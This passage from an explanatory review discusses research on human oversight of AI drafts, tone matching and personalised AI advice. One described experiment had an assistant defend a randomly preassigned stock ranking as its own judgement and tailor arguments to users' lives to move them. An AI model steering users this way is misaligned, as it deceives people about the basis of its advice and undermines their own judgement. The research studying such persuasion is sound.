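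Even without that last result, choosing better drafts is compatible with missing subtle errors. Imagine a clinician who spots every obvious error and no subtle ones, and who receives 100 drafts. Having thrown out the obviously bad drafts, the clinician uses half of the remainder, more or less at random:

| Draft | Received | Used | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Obvious error | 40 | 0 | 40 |
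| Subtle error | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The 30 used drafts contain 5 errors (0.17 per draft), and the 70 discarded drafts contain 45 (0.64 per draft). The clinician screens out obvious errors, so discernment over all 100 drafts is 40 percentage points (50% of the sound drafts accepted, minus 10% of the flawed ones). Discernment for subtle errors is zero, because the clinician accepts half of the drafts that have them and half of the sound drafts. Discarding the obvious failures also leaves subtle errors more common in the used drafts (17%) than in the discarded ones (7%).

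Most of the errors in Biro's study were subtle. The stomach-bug reply answered the right question for the right child, so a check for wrong names or unanswered questions would have missed its error.

Low use is also weak evidence that clinicians discard drafts because they spot errors. Chen and colleagues detected an error in only 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded drafts, or 79%, had no detected error. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians complained about the drafts' tone and relevance as well as their accuracy. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. A clinician may sensibly ignore a correct draft if writing a short reply is quicker.

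The Stanford figures allow a rough estimate of discernment. Flawed drafts averaged about 3.3 errors each. If the flawed drafts that clinicians used had the same average, about 11 of the 132 drafts they used were flawed. Clinicians would then have used 3.6% of the flawed drafts and 9.6% of the others, a discernment of about 6 percentage points. The difference is small mainly because they used so few drafts of any kind, but it suggests weaker judgement than the comparison of 0.27 with 0.69 does.

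Chen and colleagues used a language model to find the errors, so all of these counts depend on its accuracy. When a physician reviewed 100 of the same messages, the model's error labels matched the physician's exactly in half of them. The physician found more errors of clinical reasoning and fewer of style than the model did. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested AI judges on clinical notes with and without an introduced flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when the flaw was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. If Stanford's model has the same weakness, both used and discarded drafts lack more warnings than it counted. However, the model checked the drafts as the AI wrote them, so clinicians may have fixed some of the 36 errors before sending.

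### What experts change

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an eye hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in the draft.

Doctors who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), while those who gave instructions changed 35.4%. Across the two methods, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. The doctors cut repetition and nearly always removed closing lines that told patients to consult their doctor. Clinicians elsewhere also shorten drafts. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician shortened a 103-word draft about knee and elbow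 pain to 59 words.

Many of the additions and corrections supplied local knowledge. The ophthalmologists converted dollars to rupees, replaced the name of a surgical technique with the one more common in their practice, and warned patients to avoid dusty places. One doctor corrected advice to fast for six hours before surgery. Surgeons usually remove cataracts under local anaesthetic, for which two hours is enough.

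Doctors also objected to hedging. One said the answer to "Can I swim?" should be a definite no for the first month. Unlike a language model that drops a "may" from a radiology report, these doctors had reason to be more certain, because they knew the operation and what they wanted their patients to do.

The doctors didn't correct everything they disagreed with. One draft said that patients could wash their hair after a week. The doctor reviewing it would have said two weeks but left it, explaining, "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong". This may have been reasonable, since surgeons differ on such details. But a reviewer who corrects only what is wrong will approve advice they wouldn't have given themselves. Another doctor worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

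The doctors also saved little time by editing drafts. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and directly editing a draft took 50. Drafts left unchanged took about 21 seconds, inferred from the overall average of 28. Drafts therefore saved much time only when doctors accepted them unchanged, which gives a professional under pressure a strong reason to decide that a draft is good enough.

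In this study, other ophthalmologists rated the answers without being told how their colleagues had produced them. They gave higher marks for accuracy, completeness and safety to the answers that began as AI drafts. They rated 14 of the manually written answers as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those edited by instructing the AI. The doctors were therefore probably not relying too much on the AI when they left most drafts unchanged. But the ratings may overstate the drafts' quality. Manually written answers averaged 90 characters and the others well over 300, so the raters could see a large difference in style, and longer explanations can raise confidence without being more accurate. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the number of errors the doctors missed is unknown.

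Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured editing on a larger scale. They analysed the work of 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, who prepared abstracts of research papers for an imaginary conference. Each participant received three abstracts, either the published originals or versions by GPT-4o, along with extracts from the papers. They could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The researchers told only some of them whether a human or an AI had written the text. They then counted how many characters each participant changed:

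| Abstract written by | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 310 | 248 |
| AI | 245 | 211 |

Participants who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in AI abstracts than in human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable (73 against 68 out of 100), and people edited an abstract less when they found it more readable. Participants with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues think experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI prose, while less experienced ones mistake its smoothness for quality.

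Telling participants that an AI had written the text did not make them edit it more. The average amount of editing fell from 245 characters to 211, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that disclosure led to more extensive edits of AI text, but the averages it reports do not support this. For human text, the drop in editing was larger and statistically significant, perhaps because participants hesitated to rewrite another researcher's work.

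Reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the abstracts in each of the four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants who edited the AI text lightly therefore seem to have judged correctly that it needed little work. The experiment is weaker evidence of whether they would have caught a false claim, because the researchers didn't plant any, and the number of characters changed is a poor measure of whether someone checked the facts. Someone can rewrite half an abstract for style and leave a wrong result in place, much as some of the physicians in Biro's study edited their replies without noticing the emergency.

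Participants with doctorates in one experiment and Atlassian's managers in the other seemed less impressed by polish than less experienced people were. Both findings compare groups that differ in many other ways, but together they make it more plausible that experience makes people less swayed by polish, though they may still miss the errors in a draft.

### Confidence and checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used it for a task. According to Campus Technology's *Study: Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their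 own skills reported more, including more effort to verify and refine what the AI produced.

The survey collected workers' own accounts of their thinking and didn't record whether the output was right, so it can't show whether the confident workers missed more errors. Workers also couldn't report mistakes they never noticed. Three-quarters of the physicians in Biro's study thought the drafts were safe, and most of them would presumably have said in a survey that they had checked enough.

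The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone who uses a model to tidy up routine emails has good reason to be confident in it and to check its work only lightly, because the task is easy and a mistake would do little harm. The same person might read a contract drafted by the same model line by line. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change people's confidence in the AI while keeping the task and output quality constant.

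Anthropic's *AI fluency index* examines what users typed in conversations with the company's Claude models in January 2026. It compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool, with 8,621 in which it did not. When there was an artifact, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. They had given more precise instructions at the start, so carelessness alone does not explain the difference.

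The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*, makes a causal claim that the data don't support, because nobody assigned users to receive a polished document or a plain answer. People who ask for a working tool may have fewer facts to check than people who ask a question, and better instructions may leave less context missing. Anthropic suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that users may see no need to question something that looks finished. Anthropic also measured only what happens in the chat. A programmer who runs the code, or a manager who compares the draft with the client's freight bills, may be checking thoroughly without telling Claude.

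## Does an AI that matches the user's tone earn more trust?

The consulting manager's draft was polished and sounded like the manager, with the same short paragraphs and dry opening. Research on how people get along gives two reasons to expect this resemblance to make the draft more welcome.

Similarity-attraction is the tendency to like and trust people who resemble oneself in attitudes, values or personality. Linguistic accommodation is the way people in conversation gradually adopt each other's manner of speaking, usually without noticing, including pace, sentence length and small words such as pronouns and articles. People who match each other closely tend to report more rapport, though rapport may also cause the matching. Linguists use the term over-accommodation for matching that goes too far, such as when a consultant picks up a client's slang within minutes.

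Suppose that the manager, who writes in clipped sentences, asks what the client should do about its two warehouses. Here are two possible replies:

| Tone | Reply |
|---|---|
| Not matched | "Great question, and a fun one to dig into! I'd suggest the client closes one of the two warehouses, which would save around $400,000 a year!" |
| Matched | "I'd suggest the client closes one of the two warehouses. Saves around $400,000 a year." |

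Both replies make the same recommendation, give the same figure and leave out the same trucking costs. Matching depends on the reader as well as the text, so for a manager who likes exclamation marks, the other reply would be the matched one. An experiment on matching therefore needs both readers who write drily and readers who use exclamation marks. If both groups trust the dry reply more, the result shows a general preference for dry replies. Matching affects trust only if readers' preference depends on how they write.

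### A voice agent from 2019

Researchers tested this idea long before ChatGPT, with mixed results. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) recounts that Nass and Lee found extraverted users preferred an extraverted computer voice, though the effect was weaker in text. Isbister and Nass found the opposite, that users favoured a character whose personality complemented their own.

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice agent that tracked the user's pronouns, repetition, sentence length, speed, pitch and loudness during the conversation and adjusted its own speech to match. Thirty people talked to the agent for 15 to 20 minutes about subjects such as films and a trip to London, half of them with matching switched on. Matching made no significant difference to how much they trusted the agent or how they rated the interaction.

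The paper is better known for a subgroup result. Fourteen participants had a "high consideration" style, pausing more and speaking with more restraint. They trusted the matching agent more than the one without matching (4.6 against 3.6), while the faster, louder talkers were indifferent. But only five of the fourteen had used the agent without matching, and the test of whether the two kinds of speaker responded differently was not significant (p = 0.079). The agent was also clumsy by current standards and sometimes answered before people had finished their sentences, which may have mattered more to them than its pitch.

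### Assistants with a personality

Language models can keep a set manner throughout a conversation, so in recent experiments researchers often give them a personality and test whether users prefer one like their own. Rahman and Desai had 150 US adults plan a day trip to New York with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Their prompts set all of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to a low, medium or high level. Each prompt described the personality with adjectives and specified wording to match.

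Participants liked the medium assistant best. They rated it above the low one on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human likeness, trust, likeability and intention to use. They also rated it above the high one on intelligence and likeability. Average trust was 5.3 out of 7 for the low assistant, 5.8 for the medium and 5.5 for the high. One participant found the high version exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader".

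These results concern tone in general. To study matching, Rahman and Desai gave participants a personality questionnaire and calculated how closely each one resembled the assistant they had used:

alignment = 1 − √(Σ(*Pᵢ* − *Cᵢ*)²) / √80

Here *Pᵢ* is the participant's score on trait *i*, from 1 to 5, and *Cᵢ* is the assistant's score, which is 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance is √80, so a perfect match scores 1 and a complete opposite scores 0. A participant who scores 4 on every trait has an alignment of 0.75 with either the medium or the high assistant and 0.25 with the low one.

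Higher alignment correlated with higher ratings on all six measures, with coefficients between 0.23 and 0.30. However, Rahman and Desai did not assign alignment at random. They confirm they didn't use the personality scores to decide who got which assistant, so a participant's alignment depended partly on which assistant they got.

Alignment scores tend to be higher with the medium assistant because it is in the middle of every scale. Even a person at the extreme of all five traits would score 0.5 with it, whereas the score can fall to 0 with the low or high assistant. People who used the medium assistant, which was the best liked, therefore also tended to have the highest alignment, so liking and alignment would be correlated even if nobody cared whether the assistant resembled them.

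Most of the effect disappeared when Rahman and Desai controlled for which assistant people had used. Alignment then explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was borderline significant. None of the other effects they report was significant, though they suggest these might be detectable in a larger sample. One participant said the assistant's personality "meshed with mine", but that person, who had used the medium assistant, scored 0.65 for alignment, a looser match than the group's median of about 0.72.

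A much larger experiment found no benefit from matching the user's personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with an assistant based on GPT-5. They randomly made the assistant outgoing or reserved, and measured how extraverted each participant was. They had preregistered the prediction that people would prefer an assistant like themselves.

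Introverts and extraverts trusted the outgoing assistant equally. Introverts trusted the reserved assistant slightly less than extraverts did, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. Ratings of the assistant's competence and warmth, and of participants' satisfaction, followed the same pattern. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a partner who was also reserved. If so, the result may not apply to users who only want a document. Participants did trust an assistant more when it shared their opinion, but this is an effect of agreement rather than tone.

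Eder and colleagues also measured whether participants changed their minds. Opinions moved towards the assistant's position by almost the same amount whether it was outgoing or reserved (0.198 and 0.200), and whether its personality matched the participant's made no significant difference.

This is better evidence than the voice agent's null result, because Eder and colleagues chose their sample size to detect small effects. But they tested only one trait, in conversations of up to five minutes. They also didn't establish that participants saw the assistant as outgoing or reserved, although participants rated the outgoing version as warmer.

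### When mimicry backfires

The assistants in these two experiments kept one personality throughout and resembled some users by chance. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested a chatbot that adjusted to each user. In their experiment, 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot about everyday topics for ten minutes. For about half of them, the chatbot kept to a single tone, which its instructions described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, software analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the model instructions for adapting, such as being more casual and social.

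Participants found the chatbot with the fixed tone more satisfying and more personal. They even rated it higher for adapting to the way they talked (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5). The difference in trust was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

Brandt and Wang had predicted the opposite. They think the constant adjustments made the chatbot seem incoherent, which they compare to over-accommodation. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying how abruptly the tone changed. If they are right, a single document written in the manager's style throughout should be safer than a chatbot that keeps changing its tone.

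It is also doubtful that the adaptive chatbot matched its users more closely than the fixed one did. On a standard measure of similarity in the use of small words such as pronouns and articles, the two groups' averages did not differ significantly, although similarity declined over the conversation with the fixed chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one. Users may have done some of the matching themselves, since people adapt their language to whomever they are talking to. So the experiment suggests that telling a chatbot to keep adapting can make it less pleasant to use, but it does not show that closer matching has that effect.

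Even that conclusion is tentative, because Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and with that many, one or two can look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and the result for satisfaction (p = 0.009) just misses that threshold.

### The right tone for the task

People may care less about whether a tone suits them than about whether it suits the job. Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, had 26 people each use three assistants based on GPT-4.1. One was extraverted, meaning energetic and sociable, one was conscientious, meaning structured and careful, and one was neutral. Participants used a different assistant for each of three tasks, which were planning a holiday in Turkey, choosing a smartphone and assessing claims about a detox diet. They then rated their trust in the assistant and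 their willingness to delegate to it:

| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Smartphone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

Each style scored highest on one task. Their averages across the three tasks were almost the same (5.15, 5.18 and 5.01), so pooling the tasks would have made it look as if tone hardly matters. Participants' comments help explain the pattern. They welcomed follow-up questions when planning a holiday, but found them a hindrance when they wanted a quick phone recommendation. For the diet, they wanted evidence and sources.

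The differences between tasks were statistically significant (p = 0.037), but each figure in the table comes from only eight or nine people on average. Most participants were young men with a background in computing. The assistants also differed in length as well as tone. The extraverted one averaged 146 words a reply and the conscientious one 90, so some of the preferences may have been for longer or shorter answers.

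This small study also provides some of the best evidence for matching. The more extraverted participants were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the extraverted assistant over the conscientious one (p = 0.019). This seems to conflict with Eder and colleagues' finding, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Abukar and colleagues subtracted each person's conscientiousness from their extraversion, so their result could arise entirely from conscientious people preferring the conscientious assistant. With 26 participants, it could also be a fluke. On extraversion itself, the experiment with 1,000 people deserves far more weight.

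If the effect of the task is real, the manager may want different tones at different stages. A lively assistant could help while the team is thinking of options for the retailer, and a careful one might seem more trustworthy when the team is estimating the cost of closing a warehouse. None of these experiments used professional tasks, so this is an extrapolation from tasks about holidays and diets.

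### Ratings and decisions

A user may like an assistant's manner without being more inclined to follow its recommendations. In *The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology*, Ruijten (2021) sent people automated persuasive messages in a dominant or a submissive style. Both dominant and submissive people rated the system that matched their own personality more highly, but they were no more persuaded by it. The dominant system was more persuasive overall, even though people found it less likeable.

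In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between what people thought of an AI and what they did. In their experiment, 360 people each talked for three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o-based chatbots that collected donations for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, in every combination. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The researchers did not match the chatbots to the users, so the experiment concerns the effects of style in general.

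Style did change how competent the chatbot seemed. Participants rated the rational chatbots 0.36 points higher for competence than the emotional ones, and the optimistic chatbots 0.37 points higher than the pessimistic ones. These differences were not due to tone alone, because the rational chatbots were prompted to argue from statistics and the emotional ones to tell personal stories, so their content differed too.

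Donations did not differ reliably among the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). People did give more when they thought the chatbot was competent and trustworthy, by about €0.92 for each extra point of competence and €0.97 for each extra point of trust. If those ratings had driven the donations, pessimism should have been expensive. It lowered competence by 0.37 points and trust by 0.22, which would have cost the charity

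0.37 × €0.92 + 0.22 × €0.97 ≈ €0.55

per person. Instead, participants gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots, a small difference on the edge of significance. Perhaps people who already cared about wildlife both thought better of the chatbot and gave more. Or a gloomy appeal may have made the chatbot less impressive but the animals' plight more urgent. In either case, a designer who chose a tone by its competence ratings would not have raised more money.

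Tone therefore affects how people see an AI, but there is little evidence that matching it to the user reliably adds to that effect. The evidence is strongest for liking, where Ruijten found an effect of matching. However, the much larger experiment by Eder and colleagues found none for the outgoing assistant and a slight reverse effect for the reserved one. Perceived competence depends on which tone the AI uses, and matching has not reliably raised it. For behaviour, neither study found that matching made people more likely to be persuaded, and an experiment on ranking stocks, described in the next section, also found no effect of tone.

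None of these experiments compared correct advice with incorrect advice, so they don't show whether matching makes bad advice harder to spot. They also didn't test documents written in the user's own style. The manager may read such a draft more as their own work than as a like-minded colleague's, and people often overlook mistakes in their own writing.

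## Does advice tailored to the user's circumstances improve decisions or only steer them?

Tailoring can change the plan itself, as with the March start in the consulting manager's draft. A model can also leave its recommendation as it is and connect it to something the user cares about:

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Generic | Closing one warehouse would save about $400,000 a year. |
| Tailored | Your team is free from March, so you could have one warehouse closed before the summer. That would save about $400,000 a year. |

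The tailored argument gives the manager another reason to agree, possibly a good one, but it doesn't correct the $400,000 figure, which still leaves out the trucking costs. To test whether tailoring steers people, researchers have to change only the framing and keep the recommendation and evidence fixed. They can find out whether it improves people's work only by letting the personal information shape the result and then judging its quality.

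### An AI with a ranking to defend

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) kept the recommendation fixed. They asked 240 US adults who had invested in shares before to rank three real drug manufacturers, labelled A, B and C, as long-term investments. Each company's card showed its share price, its main financial figures and a short case for and against investing. Participants also explained their choice and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company and how confident they were in their ranking.

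Participants then discussed the companies with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which defended a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance and told it to present as its own judgement. The researchers rotated through all six possible orders, regardless of what the participant thought. In every conversation, the AI followed the same six steps, from announcing its ranking to comparing the companies in pairs and summing up, and could use only the facts on the cards. After at least five messages and at most ten minutes, participants ranked the companies again.

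The researchers varied tone matching and tailoring independently, which made four groups of 60 people. For tone matching, a personality questionnaire determined how long, enthusiastic and hedged the AI's replies were. For tailoring, the AI received the participant's age group, occupation, income, household, location and values, among other details, and had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, for example by saying "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Even the version with neither feature received the participant's first ranking and reasons. A second language model checked the transcripts and found that the AI used the company evidence as much with each feature as without it.

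The totals that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to work out how many people in each group changed their ranking:

| | Tone not matched | Tone matched | Both tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 26.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Tailored | 55.0% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| With and without tailoring | 40.8% | 53.3% | 47.1% |

Without tailoring, the AI changed about a quarter of the rankings through argument alone. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, a large effect (p < 0.001).

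People could have reconsidered without moving towards the AI's view, so the researchers also measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move:

distance = Σ |place in the participant's ranking − place in the AI's ranking|

Suppose the AI ranks the companies A, B, C and a participant starts with C, B, A. Companies A and C are each two places off, so the distance between the two rankings is 4. If the participant ends with A, C, B, the distance falls to 2, which closes half the gap. Participants who disagreed with the AI at first closed 36% of the gap on average without tailoring and 58% with it.

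The AI's advice made people much more likely to say they would invest in its top company relative to its bottom one, but tailoring added no measurable effect. The gap between their ratings of the two companies moved in the AI's favour by 27.4 points without tailoring and 27.6 points with it. The claim that tailoring changed decisions therefore rests only on how participants ranked the companies. Tailoring may have changed the order of companies they already considered nearly equal.

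Tone matching had no reliable effect on either measure. The difference in the table between 40.8% and 53.3% was not significant after correction for the eight measures of behaviour tested (p = 0.35; uncorrected p = 0.044). Even if matching did lead some people to change their rankings, participants moved no closer to the AI's ranking with matching (1.22 places) than without it (1.25).

The comparison between tone and tailoring is not quite fair, because participants hardly noticed the matched tone. It raised their ratings of how well the AI's communication style suited them by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, while tailoring raised their ratings of how much the AI drew on their own situation by 2.2 points. The experiment therefore compared weak tone matching with heavy-handed tailoring, which mentioned the user's life in every reply.

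### Influence without higher ratings

Tailoring changed what people did without making them think better of the AI:

| Rating | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Whether the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| How much the AI influenced the decision (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

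Only the last difference was statistically significant. It shows that participants were aware of the influence, although it may only mean that people who had changed their ranking said so. A company that surveyed its staff about their trust in an assistant would have missed the effect.

When a test finds no significant difference, the true difference may still be large, especially in a small sample. Rahman and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, or about half a point on the trust scale. The tests ruled out effects that large for tailoring on trust, quality and perceived correctness, and for tone matching on all the ratings. They did not rule out an effect that large for tailoring on likeability, so tailoring may have made the AI noticeably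 less likeable.

Passing the equivalence test doesn't rule out effects smaller than its limit. Trust in the AI's performance was 0.16 points higher with tailoring, and the data are compatible with a true increase of up to about 0.45 points. The researchers also chose the limit after collecting the data, which makes the tests exploratory. More importantly, they tested only the ratings for equivalence, so no such test supports the claim that tone matching leaves decisions unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on reconsidering runs from almost no effect to nearly triple the odds.

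Participants' opinions of the AI also differed from their behaviour. The further their first ranking was from the AI's, the less right they thought the AI was. Yet those who completely disagreed with the AI still moved 45% of the way towards its ranking on average, almost as far as the 50% for those who disagreed less. This need not be a lapse, because people can reasonably move part of the way towards a well-argued view while still thinking it mistaken.

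### Why influence is not overreliance

In this experiment, tailored arguments steered participants rather than helping them find the ranking that suited them. The AI drew its ranking by rotation, then had to use the participant's age and income to defend whichever order came up, whether that put the steadiest company first or last. Those facts do matter to an investment, since somebody close to retirement may want to take less risk, but they played no part in choosing the ranking. The extra movement towards the AI therefore can't have come from its ranking being a better fit.

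That still does not make it overreliance. The researchers chose three companies that an investor could defend in any order, so there was no wrong ranking to accept and no way to calculate discernment. An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose half of an AI's recommendations are right, and tailoring could work in either of two ways:

| Advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Discernment |
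|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Tailored, and easier to judge | 85% | 45% | 65% | 40 points |
| Tailored, and only more persuasive | 75% | 55% | 65% | 20 points |

Both kinds of tailoring raise overall acceptance of the AI's advice from 50% to 65%, but only one makes users better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, doubling their ability to do so. An experiment that records only how often people follow the AI cannot distinguish the two.

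Some professional decisions, like the stock task, have no correct answer. When a manager chooses between two sound growth plans for a client, an assistant that knows the manager's priorities could tip the choice. The warehouse saving is different because the figure is wrong whatever the manager's priorities are. The participants were also private investors making hypothetical choices, with no money or client at stake. Those who called themselves beginners or intermediates felt more influenced than more experienced participants (5.14 against 4.29), but there was no clear sign that experience changed the effect of tailoring.

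Tailoring can make advice less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a fictional city's plan for flood barriers, along with experts' advice to set money aside for its risks. After deciding whether to approve the experts' budget, participants talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. With some participants it related these arguments to their work, studies or hobbies, with some it added praise and emojis for warmth, and with some it did both. The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, but the combination did not have this drawback. In every group, most of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it, and neither feature detectably changed how many did.

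The AI tailored its arguments differently in the two experiments, which may explain the conflict. In the stock task, it used facts that could bear on the choice, such as income and stage of life. In the flood task, it said it would explain things using the participant's background, then offered analogies. A comparison with nursing may help a nurse understand a flood barrier, but it gives no extra reason to cut the budget, and some people may find it contrived. This explanation is untested, and neither task had a correct answer.

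### Better marketing campaigns

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) studied a task much closer to the manager's. They asked 331 US online workers with experience in design, marketing or product management to write a 300 to 400 word campaign for a start-up selling laboratory-grown ribeye steak. Beforehand, everyone took tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, and an AI interviewed them about their experience and how they liked to work. One group then used a generic assistant based on GPT-4o, while another used the same model supplied with a summary of each person's test results and interview.

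Campaigns written with the personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.005). Unlike in the stock experiment, participants also rated the personalised assistant higher. They trusted it slightly more, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and were more likely to recommend it. There was no statistical evidence that higher trust explained the better campaigns.

A third group used an assistant that had received another participant's profile, and their campaigns improved by 0.56 points, almost as much as when the assistant had the correct profile. This suggests that most of the gain did not depend on fitting the individual. However, everyone worked in related fields, so the profiles were similar and a stranger's may have fit tolerably well. It may also have been enough to give the assistant some picture of a marketing professional.

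The personalised assistant also produced more finished material and asked fewer questions, and its users kept more of its text, which could explain the scores. Their final campaigns differed from the AI's suggestions in 64.5% of their words, compared with 80.5% in the generic group. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the campaigns and gave 8 out of 10 to all 100 that an AI wrote without human help. Only about the best third of the participants' campaigns scored that high, so people could raise their scores simply by changing less of the AI's text.

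Kelley and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the AI judge was just rewarding eloquent writing. The personalised group's advantage disappeared when the judge scored the same campaigns by the criteria for an unrelated task. They also asked 200 managers, consultants and market researchers to compare pairs of campaigns from a sample of 100. Their judgements agreed well with the AI's overall (a correlation of 0.72). They tended to prefer the personalised group's campaigns, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). A sample of 100 could easily miss a real improvement, so the human ratings neither confirm nor refute the AI judge's result.

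*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) gives some reason to want that confirmation. It found that human raters considered personalised replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges overrated them. However, those judges were assessing the personalisation itself, while the judge in the marketing experiment saw only a finished campaign.

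The marketing experiment is therefore decent evidence that an assistant with more background produces work that scores better, but weak evidence that tailoring to the individual caused the improvement. It also can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of tone, because the personalised assistant was told to adapt both its content and its communication style.

### Feeling tailored to

At the end of the marketing task, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether the system had seemed tailored to their "specific needs or preferences". About 90% of those with a personalised assistant said yes, as did about 90% of those whose assistant had somebody else's profile, compared with 72.4% of the generic group.

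Kelley and colleagues also had a language model compare every reply with the user's profile. It classed 34% of the personalised assistant's replies as tailored to the user, and 7.6% of the generic assistant's. The 7.6% is a share of replies and the 72.4% is a share of users, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Users of the generic assistant sent about seven messages each on average. If the tailored replies had been distributed at random, around 44% of these users would have received at least one. On that estimate, more than a quarter of the group felt that the assistant was tailored to them without having received a single tailored reply.

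They may have been right, because the generic assistant was instructed to ask focused questions and build on what the user wrote, so it did adapt to the conversation. An assistant that develops a user's idea about steakhouses is meeting that user's needs, even if it knows nothing about the user's personality. Some may instead have recognised themselves in remarks that would suit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

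In the stock experiment, by contrast, people could tell whether the advice was tailored. On average, they rated how far the AI used their situation at 3.4 out of 7 without tailoring and 5.6 with it. Participants who got tailored advice saw their own job or income in every reply, while the others never did, and the rating questions were about exactly that. People seem to notice when an AI names facts about them, but a general feeling that the advice suits them is a poor guide to whether the AI used anything it knew. The group with the wrong profiles is even stronger evidence of this, since its members felt just as well catered for as the people whose assistant had the right ones.

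Everyday assistants also often have to guess the facts about a user. Zhang and colleagues asked people to check personal details that a language model had inferred from real conversations. Among the doubtful inferences, the most common fault was reading too much into thin evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another case, the model took "five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user. An assistant would have many chances to make that mistake with a consultant who drafts documents for many clients. The resulting advice might still feel personal to the consultant, even though it suited someone else's circumstances.

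### Five days of relationship advice

It takes more than one conversation to see whether people grow warier of a personalised assistant or come to depend on it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, followed 992 people who talked to a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The subject was relationship advice, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship, so any lesson for professional work is an extrapolation. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's started afresh every day.

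Participants' ratings of the model's competence rose by about 0.14 points a day, or a little over half a point between the first day and the last. The rise was similar in all three groups, and personalisation had no detectable effect on the first day's ratings or on how fast they grew. Ratings of usefulness and closeness followed the same pattern. Repeated use seems to have raised people's opinion of the model, although the topic also changed from day to day, which may account for part of the rise. The trial did not measure the quality of the advice, so it doesn't show whether the growing confidence was justified.

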